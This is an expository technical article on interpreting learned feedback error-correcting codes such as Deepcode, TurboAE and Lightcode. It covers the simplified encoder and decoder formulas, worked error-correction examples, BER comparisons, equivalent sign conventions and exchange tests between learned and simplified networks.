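Zhou and colleagues described the three units without recurrence by plotting their combined contribution to the parity symbols. The resulting curve was close to the hinge that Kim and colleagues had found, which is zero on one side of a point and has a constant slope on the other.

The other two units, $h_4$ and $h_5$, required a different method. The researchers tracked the units' values as the encoder processed random messages and noise. Unit $h_4$ was nearly always 1 and $h_5$ nearly always −1. Both enter the parity symbols with the same weight, so they usually cancel out.

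Zhou and colleagues call the exceptions outliers. Unit $h_4$ fell below 1 only when the previous bit was 0 and the noise at the previous step had been unusually large. Unit $h_5$ rose above −1 only when the previous bit was 1 and the noise had been large in the opposite directions. An outlier in either unit breaks the cancellation and shifts both parity symbols.

PCA would probably have missed these units, because a unit that is 1 on 99% of steps and 0 on the rest has a variance of only about 0.01. But a code designed for one error in 10,000 bits depends on its response to rare noise, and these two units produce that response. This may also be why the balanced reduction did badly despite preserving almost all the energy.

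### The formulas

Let $r_i$ be the harmful part of the first-phase noise. It equals $n_i$ if the noise pushed the plain symbol towards the wrong bit, and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues' encoder is then

$$c_{i,1} = e_1 r_i - e_2(h_{i,4} + h_{i,5}), \qquad c_{i,2} = -e_1 r_i - e_2(h_{i,4} + h_{i,5})$$

The two units depend on the previous bit. If it was 0, then $h_{i,5} = -1$ and

$$h_{i,4} = \tanh(-k_1 n_{i-1} + k_2 n_{i-1,1} - k_3 n_{i-1,2} + k_4)$$

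If it was 1, then $h_{i,4} = 1$ and $h_{i,5}$ has the same expression with $-k_4$ in place of $k_4$. The letters $e$ and $k$ stand for positive coefficients learned in training.

The pair of parity symbols carries two separate pieces of information. Subtracting one symbol from the other cancels the hidden-unit terms and leaves $2e_1 r_i$, which gives the decoder information about the noise on the current bit. Adding them cancels $r_i$ and leaves $-2e_2(h_{i,4} + h_{i,5})$, a correction for the previous bit.

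Sending only the harmful noise $r_i$ also takes half the average power of sending $n_i$, because $r_i$ is zero half of the time. Under the same power limit, the encoder can make this part of the signal $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, which protects it better against noise in the second phase.

Let $q_i = y_{i,1} - y_{i,2}$ be the difference between the two parity symbols as received at step $i$, and $s_i = y_{i,1} + y_{i,2}$ their sum. The decoder combines the plain symbol with the difference from the current step and the sum from the next one:

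$$o_{i,j} = \tanh\big(d_{j,4} + d_{j,1}\,y_i - d_{j,2}\,q_i - d_{j,3}\,s_{i+1}\big)$$

It computes five such values with different coefficients, adds them with weights $l_j$, and converts the total into a probability that the bit is 1. It chooses 1 if the probability is at least 0.5.

Of the 43 parameters in the reduced version, six are coefficients in the encoder formulas, 25 are coefficients in the decoder formulas, and 12 distribute power among the symbols. Judging by the layer sizes, about 62,000 of the original Deepcode's 65,000 parameters belong to the decoder, so most of the reduction took place there.

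### One bit, corrected twice

Suppose the bit is 0, so the transmitter sends −1. Noise of +1.5 turns it into 0.5, which looks like a 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $e_1 = e_2 = 1$, $k_1 = k_2 = k_3 = 1$ and $k_4 = 4$, and assume that nothing went wrong at the previous step. Instead of five decoder values, we can use a single score, whose sign gives the bit:

$$y_i - \tfrac{1}{2}(y_{i,1} - y_{i,2}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(y_{i+1,1} + y_{i+1,2})$$

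The noise was harmful, so $r_i = 1.5$ and the encoder sends parity symbols of 1.5 and −1.5. If they arrive intact, half their difference is 1.5. Subtracting this from 0.5 gives −1, the value the transmitter sent, and the decoder correctly chooses 0.

Suppose the noise on the parity symbols is −1.2 and +1.2. They then arrive as 0.3 and −0.3, and half their difference is only 0.3. The score becomes 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which would give the wrong bit.

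The encoder receives this noise through the feedback before the next step. Because the bit was 0, $h_5$ stays at −1, while $h_4$ becomes tanh(−1.5 − 1.2 − 1.2 + 4) = tanh(0.1), or about 0.1. The two units no longer cancel, which raises both of the next parity symbols by 0.9. Half the sum of these increases is 0.9, so the score falls from 0.2 to −0.7, and the decoder again outputs 0.

The third row of the table adds noise of −1 to each of the next step's parity symbols.

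| Noise on this step's parity symbols | Noise on the next step's | Score from plain symbol | After the difference | After the next sum | Decoded bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.01 | 0 |
| −1.2 and +1.2 | None | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.70 | 0 |
| −1.2 and +1.2 | −1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 1 (wrong) |

In the last case, the noise cancels the rise meant to repair the damage, and the formulas provide no further correction.

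If the feedback is noisy, the encoder knows only the sum of the channel noise and the feedback noise, so noise that looks slightly helpful may have been harmful. In the retrained networks, the corner of the hinge moved away from zero as the feedback got noisier. Zhou and colleagues added two parameters that let the corner move in their formulas too, so that the encoder also sends corrections in doubtful cases. With this change, the formulas performed about as well as the five-unit network on noisy feedback.

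### Error rates, and which network is the "original"

Zhou and colleagues compare their formulas with an "original" encoder and decoder. These are the retrained networks with five hidden units each, not the 50-unit Deepcode, since the follow-up paper reports exactly the same BER at 0 dB, $6.375 \times 10^{-5}$, for a learned encoder and decoder of that size.

| Encoder and decoder | BER at 0 dB | BER at 2 dB |
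|---|---|---|
| Retrained network, 5 units | $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Formulas, 43 parameters | $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-10}$ |

At 0 dB, the formulas make about 19% more errors than the five-unit network. Replacing the formulas for either the encoder or the decoder with the learned version changes the BER little at this SNR. The 50-unit Deepcode is much better than both the formulas and the five-unit network. Zhou and colleagues report that a seven-unit version of their encoder lowered the BER by an order of magnitude, to a level comparable to the 50-unit network's, so the 43-parameter formulas must make roughly ten times as many errors as the 50-unit network.

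At 2 dB the formulas produce about a fifteenth as many errors as the five-unit network. A BER this low means about one error in 1.8 billion bits, so measuring it accurately takes a very long simulation. The formulas also outperform the 50-unit Deepcode at high SNR. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the formulas have the hinge built in. In the five-unit network, the hinge flattened towards a straight line as the channel became cleaner, perhaps because there were too few errors for the network to learn the right shape.

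This is useful for designing a better code. But the formulas explain the network least accurately where they perform best, because they keep a hinge that the network has largely lost.

### A third correction

The follow-up paper *Higher-order Interpretations of Deepcode, a Learned Feedback Code* (Zhou, Devroye and colleagues, 2024) examines the failure in the last row of the worked example. Zhou and colleagues ran the formulas and a learned seven-unit network on the same messages with the same noise, and collected the bits that only the formulas got wrong. They then looked for noises near each error that correlated with the value of the misread bit.

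The noises on the plain symbol, on its two parity symbols and on the next two parity symbols had correlations between 0.80 and 0.96 in absolute value, and all the other features were below 0.1. Grouping the errors by these five noises gave one cluster for each value of the bit. The cluster for bit 0 had the same pattern as the worked example, in which the first three noises make the first correction fail, and large negative noise on both of the next parity symbols makes the second fail.

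The seven-unit encoder has two more units that deal with this pattern. Let $u_i = m_1 n_{i,1} + m_2 n_{i,2}$ be a weighted sum of the noises on the two parity symbols at step $i$. Zhou and colleagues approximate the two units by

$$h_{i,6} = \tanh(m_5 + u_{i-1} + m_4 h_{i-1,7} + m_3 h_{i-1,4})$$

$$h_{i,7} = \tanh(m_5 - u_{i-1} + m_4 h_{i-1,6} - m_3 h_{i-1,5})$$

and add $e_3(h_{i,7} - h_{i,6})$ to both parity symbols. Both units are normally close to 1, so they cancel. In the failed example, let every $m$ and $e_3$ equal 1. Two steps after the original bit, $h_6$ becomes about tanh(1 − 2 + 1 + 0.1) = tanh(0.1), or 0.1, while $h_7$ stays at 1. Both parity symbols rise by 0.9. If the decoder subtracts half their sum as well, the score drops from 0.3 to −0.6, and the bit is right again.

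This third correction can also change the score of the next bit. The sum two steps after one bit is also the sum one step after the next, and the decoder cannot distinguish which bit a change is meant to correct. If the next bit is a 1 with a score of 1, the correction in the example lowers its score to 0.1, and a little more noise would flip the bit. The terms with $m_4$, through which $h_6$ and $h_7$ influence each other, partly prevent this by triggering an opposite correction at the following step. Zhou and colleagues call this mutual influence "entanglement".

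To test these additions, they paired several encoders with a learned five-unit decoder at 0 dB. The second-order formulas had a BER of $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$. Adding the third correction without entanglement lowered it to $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, and adding entanglement lowered it to $6.4 \times 10^{-6}$. The learned seven-unit encoder had a BER of $5.4 \times 10^{-6}$, so the formulas with both additions achieved most of its improvement over the second-order formulas.

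The decoder was harder to simplify. Letting the existing formula use the sums from more steps helped only a little, because correcting one bit kept damaging its neighbours. The researchers therefore wrote a decoder with two stages. In the first, it estimates every bit from its plain symbol and the difference between its parity symbols. In the second, it adds the sums from the next three steps and compares versions of the result that give these sums different weights. If the versions disagree strongly, the later corrections were probably meant for this bit, so the decoder adjusts the neighbouring bits to compensate. For the bit that follows, the adjustment is

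$$f'_{i+1} = \tanh\big(\tanh^{-1}(f_{i+1}) + \Delta_i\big)$$

where $f_{i+1}$ is an estimate for that bit and $\Delta_i$ measures the disagreement about bit $i$. A similar pass in the other direction adjusts the bit before. This corresponds to the two directions in which the original GRU reads the symbols.

The table shows how each decoder performed with the third-order encoder at 0 dB.

| Decoder formulas | BER |
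|---|---|
| One stage, sum from the next step | $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| One stage, sums from the next two steps | $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| One stage, sums from the next three steps | $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Two stages, sums from the next three steps | $8.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The complete model has 90 parameters and makes about a ninth as many errors at 0 dB as the one with 43. It still makes about twice as many as the learned seven-unit pair, which has a BER of $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$. At −1 dB, the 50-unit Deepcode is still better, presumably because noise on a channel this noisy often lasts longer than three corrections can handle. At 2 dB, the 90-parameter model is worse than the 43-parameter one. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the larger model is harder to train when errors are rare, or that longer corrections are unnecessary on a clean channel.

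The extra accuracy also makes the explanation harder to read. The encoder formulas now have only 12 coefficients, each with a clear role, but the two-stage decoder has 66. We can say what the decoder's two passes are for, but its individual coefficients are much harder to interpret.

### What the formulas explain

Zhou and colleagues took the form of their first set of formulas from a retrained five-unit network. They then trained the coefficients to transmit messages well, and say they did not fit them to Deepcode's outputs. The formulas may therefore work differently from Deepcode, because the five-unit network may not work like the 50-unit one and the trained formulas may not work like the five-unit network.

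A similar BER doesn't close either gap, because two codes can make the same number of errors on completely different noise. A more informative test would feed both encoders the same bits and noise and compare their parity symbols one by one. The follow-up comes closer to this by comparing errors on identical noise, but it does so to improve the formulas, and the comparison is with a seven-unit network.

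Teacher-student training might have reduced the first gap, because the small network would have learned from the large one. Zhou and colleagues preferred direct retraining because it gave a lower BER. That makes sense for designing a code, but it makes the result a weaker explanation of Deepcode.

Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the original works in a similar way. The hinge is well supported, because Kim and colleagues saw it in the 50-unit encoder itself. They also published correlations between that encoder's parity symbols and the message bits, which can be used to check the second correction. According to the formulas, the current bit should affect the two parity symbols in opposite directions, since $r_i$ enters them with opposite signs. The previous bit should affect both in the same direction, because the correction raises both symbols after a 0 and lowers both after a 1.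 The bit before that should also affect both in the same direction, because of the third correction.

| Message bit | Correlation with first parity symbol | Correlation with second parity symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Current | −0.42 | 0.57 |
| Previous | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| Two before | −0.10 | −0.05 |

All six signs agree with the formulas. This is encouraging, because Kim and colleagues measured these values years before anyone proposed the formulas. But a correlation with the previous bit doesn't show that the encoder responds to the right pattern of noise. To test that, one could give the 50-unit encoder a 0 followed by the noises in the worked example and check whether the sum of the next two parity symbols rises, and whether it falls for a 1 with the opposite noises.

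Given the role of $h_4$ and $h_5$ in the five-unit network, holding $h_4$ at 1 should make the encoder lose its second correction for bits that are 0 but keep it for bits that are 1. Holding $h_5$ at −1 should do the reverse.

The influence lengths suggest that even a successful test would leave part of Deepcode unexplained. A change in the parity noise affects the original encoder for three or four steps but the 43-parameter formulas for only one. The third correction makes the effect last longer, but the follow-up's results at −1 dB imply that the original still does something the formulas don't.

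Zhou and colleagues have since described the limits of their work in similar terms. Zhou, Devroye and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Posterior-Mean Feedback Codes for AWGN Channels*, say that their earlier interpretations "remain approximations of learned codes". They now propose a code that they derived mathematically instead of extracting it from a network. The transmitter works out the receiver's best estimate of the message and sends the remaining error. For a single bit, this reduces to a formula that Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú published in 2011:

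$$x = \frac{w\,d}{1 + e^{wS}}$$

Here $w$ is the bit as −1 or +1, $d$ sets the power, and $S$ measures how strongly the symbols received so far favour +1 over −1. The transmitter sends about 5% of $d$ when those symbols favour the correct bit with $wS = 3$, and about 95% when they favour the wrong bit equally strongly ($wS = -3$). Like Deepcode's hinge, the formula saves power for the bits the receiver is more likely to get wrong, so information theorists knew a version of this principle before Deepcode learned its own.

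For three-bit messages sent in nine transmissions with noiseless feedback, the new code has eight learned parameters. It had a lower message error rate than Lightcode, a learned code with about 7,300 parameters that Zhou and colleagues regard as the best of its kind.

Other researchers have found parts of the same strategy in later learned codes. *Deep Broadcast Feedback Codes* (Malayter, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advantage of learned codes for several receivers to nonlinear structures that save power, and presents an analytical code inspired by those structures. *Deep Variable-Length Feedback Codes* (2026) traces how a learned encoder responds to particular bits when the noise is fixed. The encoder's first transmission carries the message, and later ones mainly cancel accumulated noise, as in the Schalkwijk-Kailath scheme. These studies suggest that sending the message first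 and correcting harmful noise afterwards is a good general strategy, but they can't show how the original Deepcode carries it out.

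## Why an encoder and decoder trained together need different tests

For a single network, researchers can usually compare an explanation with the output the task requires. A three-bit memory has to report the latest pulse on each input, and a sentiment classifier has to classify the sentiment correctly. But Deepcode's encoder has no required output. Its parity symbols are good if the decoder can use them to recover the message, and many different signals would work equally well.

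Zhou and colleagues cite fixed-point analysis, pictures of individual cells and probabilistic interpretations of the hidden state as earlier ways to explain recurrent networks. They say none is "immediately applicable" to learned codes, but only briefly explain why. The table separates their reasons from inferences about how the code works.

| Difference from a single network | Basis |
|---|---|
| The encoder and decoder learn together | Stated by Zhou and colleagues |
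| They handle exponentially many messages | Stated by Zhou and colleagues |
| They learn in the presence of channel noise | Stated by Zhou and colleagues |
| Feedback calls for new techniques | Stated by Zhou and colleagues, but without a detailed reason |
| The encoder has no correct output of its own | Inference from the joint training |
| Rare noise matters most, and variance-based methods may discard it | Inference from their results |
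| The values returned to the encoder depend on what it sent | Inference from the channel |

The differences don't rule out every older method. Zhou and colleagues themselves used pruning, plots and recordings of single units.

### A score for the encoder, but no correct signal

Work on TurboAE qualifies the claim that an encoder has no standard of its own. TurboAE, which *Turbo Autoencoder* (2019) introduced, is a learned code without feedback, built from convolutional networks instead of recurrent ones. Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, split the training loss of such a code into two parts:

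$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big( H(U_i \mid Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(U_i = 1 \mid Y)\,\Vert\, g_i(Y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here $U_i$ is a message bit, $Y$ is the received signal, and $g_i(Y)$ is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the bit is 1. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect decoder, so for a given channel it depends only on the encoder. The second term is the loss added by the decoder's errors in estimating the probabilities. Suppose the bit has a 90% chance of being 1 given the received signal, but the decoder outputs 70%. The average loss is then 0.64 bits, of which 0.47 come from the encoder and the channel and 0.17 from the decoder.

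The encoder can therefore be scored separately, but the score doesn't determine which signal it should send. Reversing the sign of every symbol, for example, leaves the score unchanged if the noise is symmetric. By contrast, Devroye and colleagues prove that for a given encoder, only one set of decoder probabilities minimises the loss. Researchers can in principle check a decoder against those probabilities, and two good decoders will agree closely even if they compute their answers differently. When Devroye and colleagues replaced a learned decoder with BCJR, a standard decoding algorithm, the error rate hardly changed. They suggest that the network may have learned a similar algorithm, but the similar error rates are weak evidence for that.

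The encoder's score takes a lot of computation, because the direct method compares the received signal with every possible message. Devroye and colleagues did this for 16-bit messages, of which there are 65,536. They trained an encoder on the score alone, then trained a decoder for 100-bit messages. The pair performed slightly worse than TurboAE above 1 dB, perhaps because the encoder was trained on such short messages. The pair still worked well enough to show that a useful encoder doesn't have to be trained alongside a neural decoder.

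A lower loss doesn't guarantee fewer errors either. On an artificial channel that Devroye and colleagues constructed, the encoder with the lowest loss (0.943) had a BER of 0.403, while another with a loss of 0.969 had a BER of 0.400.

Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a similar split for whole messages and apply it to Lightcode, so the principle extends to codes with feedback. But Deepcode's 50-bit messages have about $10^{15}$ possible values, far too many to compare one by one.

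### More messages than classes

Deepcode also has too many possible messages to have a cluster for each one, so the kind of picture that worked for intent detection, where requests with seven intents ended in seven clusters, won't work here. If its four million training examples were all different messages, they covered only about one in 280 million of the possible messages.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *LEARN Codes*, give the same reason for treating learned codes differently from other networks that compress and reconstruct data. They compared recurrent encoder-decoder pairs with fully connected ones, in which every input has its own weights. The two performed similarly on 4-bit messages, of which there are only 16. On 100-bit messages, the fully connected pair did worse than repeating each bit. A recurrent network reuses its weights at every position, so it can handle messages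 it has never encountered.

Because of this reuse, Zhou and colleagues could describe Deepcode's encoder by sorting its states according to the current and previous bits, which gives four combinations instead of $10^{15}$. Clusters can still help if they represent recent bits and noise rather than whole messages.

### What noise changes

In the three-bit memory, setting the input to zero revealed how the network stores information between pulses. The equivalent step in Deepcode is to set the noise to zero, which reveals much less. Without noise, $h_4$ and $h_5$ cancel in the simplified encoder, and both parity symbols are about 0. A fixed-point search would find the state in which the encoder has nothing to correct.

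Noise also makes ordinary agreement between two codes uninformative. At 0 dB, the five-unit network and the formulas each get fewer than one bit in 10,000 wrong, so they would agree on at least 99.98% of bits even if they never made the same mistake. The informative cases are the rare ones where at least one of them fails. PCA may discard these cases, because the units that respond to them hardly vary.

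The mechanism that an encoder and decoder learn together can depend on the kind of noise used in training. Jiang and colleagues trained one encoder-decoder pair on normally distributed noise and another on noise with more extreme values. The second pair's encoder spread the effect of each bit over more symbols, and its decoder reacted less to a single large disturbance. An explanation of a learned code should therefore specify the channel it applies to.

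### Replaying a signal that the encoder would have changed

Feedback complicates causal interventions. Suppose Deepcode's encoder sends a parity symbol of 0.9 and the channel adds noise of 0.2. The receiver returns 1.1, and the encoder subtracts 0.9 to recover the noise. A researcher then silences a hidden unit, which makes the encoder send 0, but still replays the recorded feedback of 1.1. The encoder subtracts 0 and treats all 1.1 as noise, so it may correct an error that never happened.

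To avoid this, the researcher should replay the noise of 0.2 and recompute the received symbol. Deepcode's recurrent network receives only the noise, so its later inputs are then the same as before the intervention. Lightcode's encoder receives the returned values, so its later inputs change whenever its earlier outputs do, even if the noise is identical. The intervention has to include that change.

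If the feedback is noisy, the transmitter also has an inaccurate record of what the receiver got. Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain that in their own code, even small feedback noise makes the transmitter's and receiver's estimates of the message increasingly diverge over several rounds. An explanation that tracks only one of these estimates would miss this cause of failure.

### Changing the convention in both networks

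Two networks trained together can use any signal that works. In the worked example for Deepcode, noise of 1.5 turned a transmitted −1 into 0.5. Suppose the encoder sends this noise as a single parity symbol of 1.5. The decoder subtracts the received symbol from 0.5 and chooses 0 if the result is negative. An alternative encoder sends −1.5, and its decoder adds the received symbol to 0.5. The table shows the results when the channel adds 0.2 to the parity symbol.

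| Encoder | Decoder | Parity symbol sent | Parity symbol received | Score | Decoded bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.5 | 1.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −1.5 | −1.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Original | Reversed | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1 (wrong) |
| Reversed | Original | −1.5 | −1.3 | 1.8 | 1 (wrong) |

The encoders and decoders work only in matched pairs. In the one-unit network, reversing two weights changed the hidden state but not the output. Here the reversal also changes the encoder's output, and only the decoded message stays the same.

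The matched pairs have the same error rate, but they don't fail on the same noise. If the channel adds −1.2 to the parity symbol, the original pair's score is 0.2, which gives the wrong bit, while the reversed pair's score is −2.2. If the channel adds +1.2, the reversed pair fails and the original succeeds. Running equivalent codes on identical noise can therefore make them look different, so a fair comparison has to reverse the noise along with the symbol.

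TurboAE has the same freedom. Devroye, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpreting Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* that a function and the one that outputs the opposite bits are equivalent for the network, so training may arrive at either.

### Eight equivalent forms of the simplified Deepcode

Zhou and colleagues list eight equivalent forms of their 43-parameter model. The units $h_4$ and $h_5$ can each rest at 1 or −1, which gives four combinations, and the parity symbols can have either of two sign patterns. They trained all eight forms and measured their BER at 0 dB.

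| Resting values of $h_4$ and $h_5$ | BER, first sign pattern | BER, second sign pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | $7.60 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.82 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| −1 and −1 | $7.87 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.73 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1 and 1 | $7.73 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.97 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| −1 and 1 | $7.83 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.79 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The decoder does not depend on the encoder's resting values, because reversing $h_4$ and its output weight leaves both parity symbols unchanged. The second sign pattern, however, reverses the second parity symbol, so the decoder has to add the current pair of symbols and subtract the next pair, instead of subtracting the current pair and adding the next.

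The signs of the correlations in the 50-unit encoder agreed with the formulas, but a disagreement would not by itself have refuted the proposed mechanism. An equally good encoder could have the second sign pattern, in which the current bit pushes both parity symbols in the same direction and the previous bit pushes them in opposite directions.

The eight forms aren't a complete list. If the two symbols have independent noise of equal strength and only their total power is limited, the networks can also rotate them. For example, the encoder could send

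$$\frac{c_{i,1} - c_{i,2}}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,e_1 r_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{c_{i,1} + c_{i,2}}{\sqrt{2}} = -\sqrt{2}\,e_2(h_{i,4} + h_{i,5})$$

After this rotation, one symbol would carry only the noise on the current bit, and the other only the correction for the previous bit. The decoder could undo the rotation and perform exactly as before, provided the encoder also rotated the noise it recovers from the feedback. This version would be easier to interpret, but nothing in training favors it. Researchers should therefore look for the rotation or reversal that makes two encoders most alike before comparing them symbol by symbol.

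### Exchanging one network at a time

The exchange test pairs a learned encoder with a simplified decoder, or a simplified encoder with a learned decoder, and checks whether the two can still communicate. *Evaluating interpretations of deep-learned error-correcting codes* (Mulgund, Shekhar and colleagues, 2022) presents this as a general way to study systems with several learned components. Replacing one component at a time can show which one is responsible for a gain or a loss.

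Zhou and colleagues ran the test with the five-unit networks and their formulas.

| Encoder | Decoder | BER at 0 dB | BER at 2 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | $6.38 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.42 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Formulas | Learned | $7.62 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.30 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Learned | Formulas | $7.50 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.35 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Formulas | Formulas | $7.60 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.69 \times 10^{-10}$ |

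At 0 dB, the three pairs that include formulas differ by less than 2%, which means little because the eight equivalent forms varied by 5%. All three make 18% to 19% more errors than the learned pair.

Replacing both networks reduces performance no more than replacing one, although independent losses should add up. The learned networks may share a small extra correction. The encoder has to send it and the decoder has to use it, so replacing either network removes the whole benefit. The five-unit encoder responds to large parity noise for one step longer than the formulas do, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

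At 2 dB, the encoder formulas alone reduce errors by a factor of about 6.5, compared with 1.6 for the decoder formulas alone. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the encoder, which supports Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that its built-in hinge is what helps on clean channels.

### What a compatible pair proves

The meaning of a successful exchange depends on what the researchers trained afterwards:

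- If they froze both networks and the new pair works, the two networks use compatible conventions.
- If they trained the replacement to work with a frozen partner, the replacement is capable of using the partner's convention.
- If they retrained the partner, the signal contains enough usable information, but the original partner might not have understood it.

Zhou and colleagues don't specify which of these they did. Their results with seven-unit encoders at 0 dB offer a clue.

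| Encoder | Decoder | BER |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 7 units | Learned, 7 units | $4.05 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Formulas, 7 units | Learned, 7 units | $4.07 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Learned, 7 units | Learned, 5 units | $5.42 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Formulas, 7 units | Learned, 5 units | $6.42 \times 10^{-6}$ |

A five-unit decoder works well with the seven-unit encoder, although the five-unit encoder has no equivalent of the third correction. If the decoder had trained only with the five-unit encoder, it would have had to use a correction it had never received, encoded in another pair's convention. It seems more likely that the researchers trained a five-unit decoder for the new encoder. In that case, the exchange supports the claim that the formulas work as a code, but gives less evidence that they send the same signal as the learned encoder.

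A decoder can adapt quite easily. When Jiang and colleagues moved a trained encoder and decoder to a channel with a different kind of noise, retraining only the decoder lowered the error rate, though retraining both networks helped more. A researcher testing for a shared convention should therefore report the result obtained before any retraining.

Even an exchange between frozen networks can't show that the replacement works the same way inside as the original. The four private forms of the simplified encoder send identical symbols from different hidden states. These forms differ only trivially, but a frozen decoder would produce the same output for any mechanism that sent those symbols.

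### TurboAE works with the wrong encoder bits

TurboAE shows how different two successful encoders can be. In the version that researchers have analysed, three convolutional networks each turn the same 100-bit message into a stream of 100 bits, with the third reading the message in a shuffled order. Devroye, Mohammadi and colleagues measured the influence of each message bit, the probability that flipping it changes a given output bit. The architecture allowed each output bit to depend on nine neighbouring message bits, but after training each depended on only five.

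With so few inputs, they could write exact formulas. Away from the ends of the message, the third stream is

$$u_1 \oplus u_2 \oplus u_4 \oplus \bar{u}_3\bar{u}_5$$

where $u_1$ to $u_5$ are the five message bits and $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ. The last term is 1 only if $u_3$ and $u_5$ are both 0. The researchers also looked for the best approximation that uses only $\oplus$, and found four equally good ones. The table shows how each replaces the last term.

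| $u_3$ | $u_5$ | Exact term | 0 | $1 \oplus u_3$ | $1 \oplus u_5$ | $1 \oplus u_3 \oplus u_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

Each approximation is wrong in one case out of four. They fail in different cases, so they are not equivalent in the way that the eight forms of Deepcode are. When the bits at the ends of the message are included, the best approximations differed from the three learned streams in about 10%, 1.5% and 24.3% of positions.

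Mulgund and colleagues paired exact and approximate encoders with either BCJR decoders or learned decoders given extra training. They tentatively concluded that the nonlinear terms hardly affect TurboAE's performance. An encoder can therefore pass an exchange test even if its bits differ from the learned encoder's in nearly a quarter of the positions in one stream, as long as its decoder can adapt. The approximation is a good explanation of why the code performs well, but it describes the learned encoder's output poorly.

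The environment can also distort the result of an exchange. On a channel with many extreme noise values, TurboAE's learned decoder had beaten a BCJR decoder that assumed normally distributed noise. When Mulgund and colleagues gave BCJR the correct noise model, it outperformed TurboAE, so the earlier result came from BCJR's wrong assumption about the noise rather than a general advantage of the learned decoder.

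### Measuring memory in LEARN codes

Some measurements don't depend on the convention. Jiang and colleagues flipped one message bit in their recurrent codes, which have no feedback, and measured how far the change spread through the transmitted symbols. They called this extent the "significant recurrent length". Zhou and colleagues' influence length is similar but adds a fixed threshold. Reversing the sign of every symbol changes neither measure, so researchers can use both to compare encoder-decoder pairs that learned different conventions.

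LEARN codes have to decode each bit after a short delay of $D$ steps. With $D = 1$, the effect of a message bit on the encoder's output faded after two bits, and it lasted longer when $D$ was larger. In another code, whose encoder could read the whole 100-bit message, the effect reached at most 10 steps back and 16 forward.

To test the decoder, Jiang and colleagues added a disturbance of 5 to one received symbol. In the LEARN codes, the decoder's output changed most $D$ positions later, and the effect faded after about $2D$. They take this as a sign that the decoder learned to coordinate with the encoder. The measurement shows that both networks adapted to the delay, but it can't show that they agree on a signal. In the example with reversed parity symbols, the mixed pairs would have the same lengths as the matched ones but would still decode the bit wrongly.

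### Learned codes explained in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still tends to explain the encoder more fully than the decoder. *Interpreting KO Codes* (Shekhar, Devroye and colleagues, 2025) studies a learned code without feedback by removing parts of its encoder. The paper's interpretation greatly reduces the number of encoder parameters, and the paper discusses how far the decoder can be interpreted.

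In a 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues plotted the second transmission of Lightcode, a feedback code, against the noise on the first for three-bit messages, treating the eight messages as levels on a line. For the inner levels, the correction was roughly proportional to the noise, because noise in either direction moves the signal towards a neighbouring level. For the two end levels, noise pointing outwards needed little correction. Deepcode's hinge fits this pattern, since a single bit has only two levels and both are ends.

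The researchers' own mathematically derived code produces a similar curve by sending the error in the receiver's best estimate. The similarity suggests a reason for Lightcode's curve, but doesn't show that Lightcode computes the same estimate. The plot also covers only one transmission and leaves out the decoder.

Codes with active feedback will be harder to explain, because the receiver encodes what it sends back. Zhou and colleagues describe two learned codes of this kind, ActiveFB and BAAF, in which the forward encoder, feedback encoder and decoder are trained together. With three networks instead of two, a complete exchange test would need eight combinations of learned and simplified networks instead of four.
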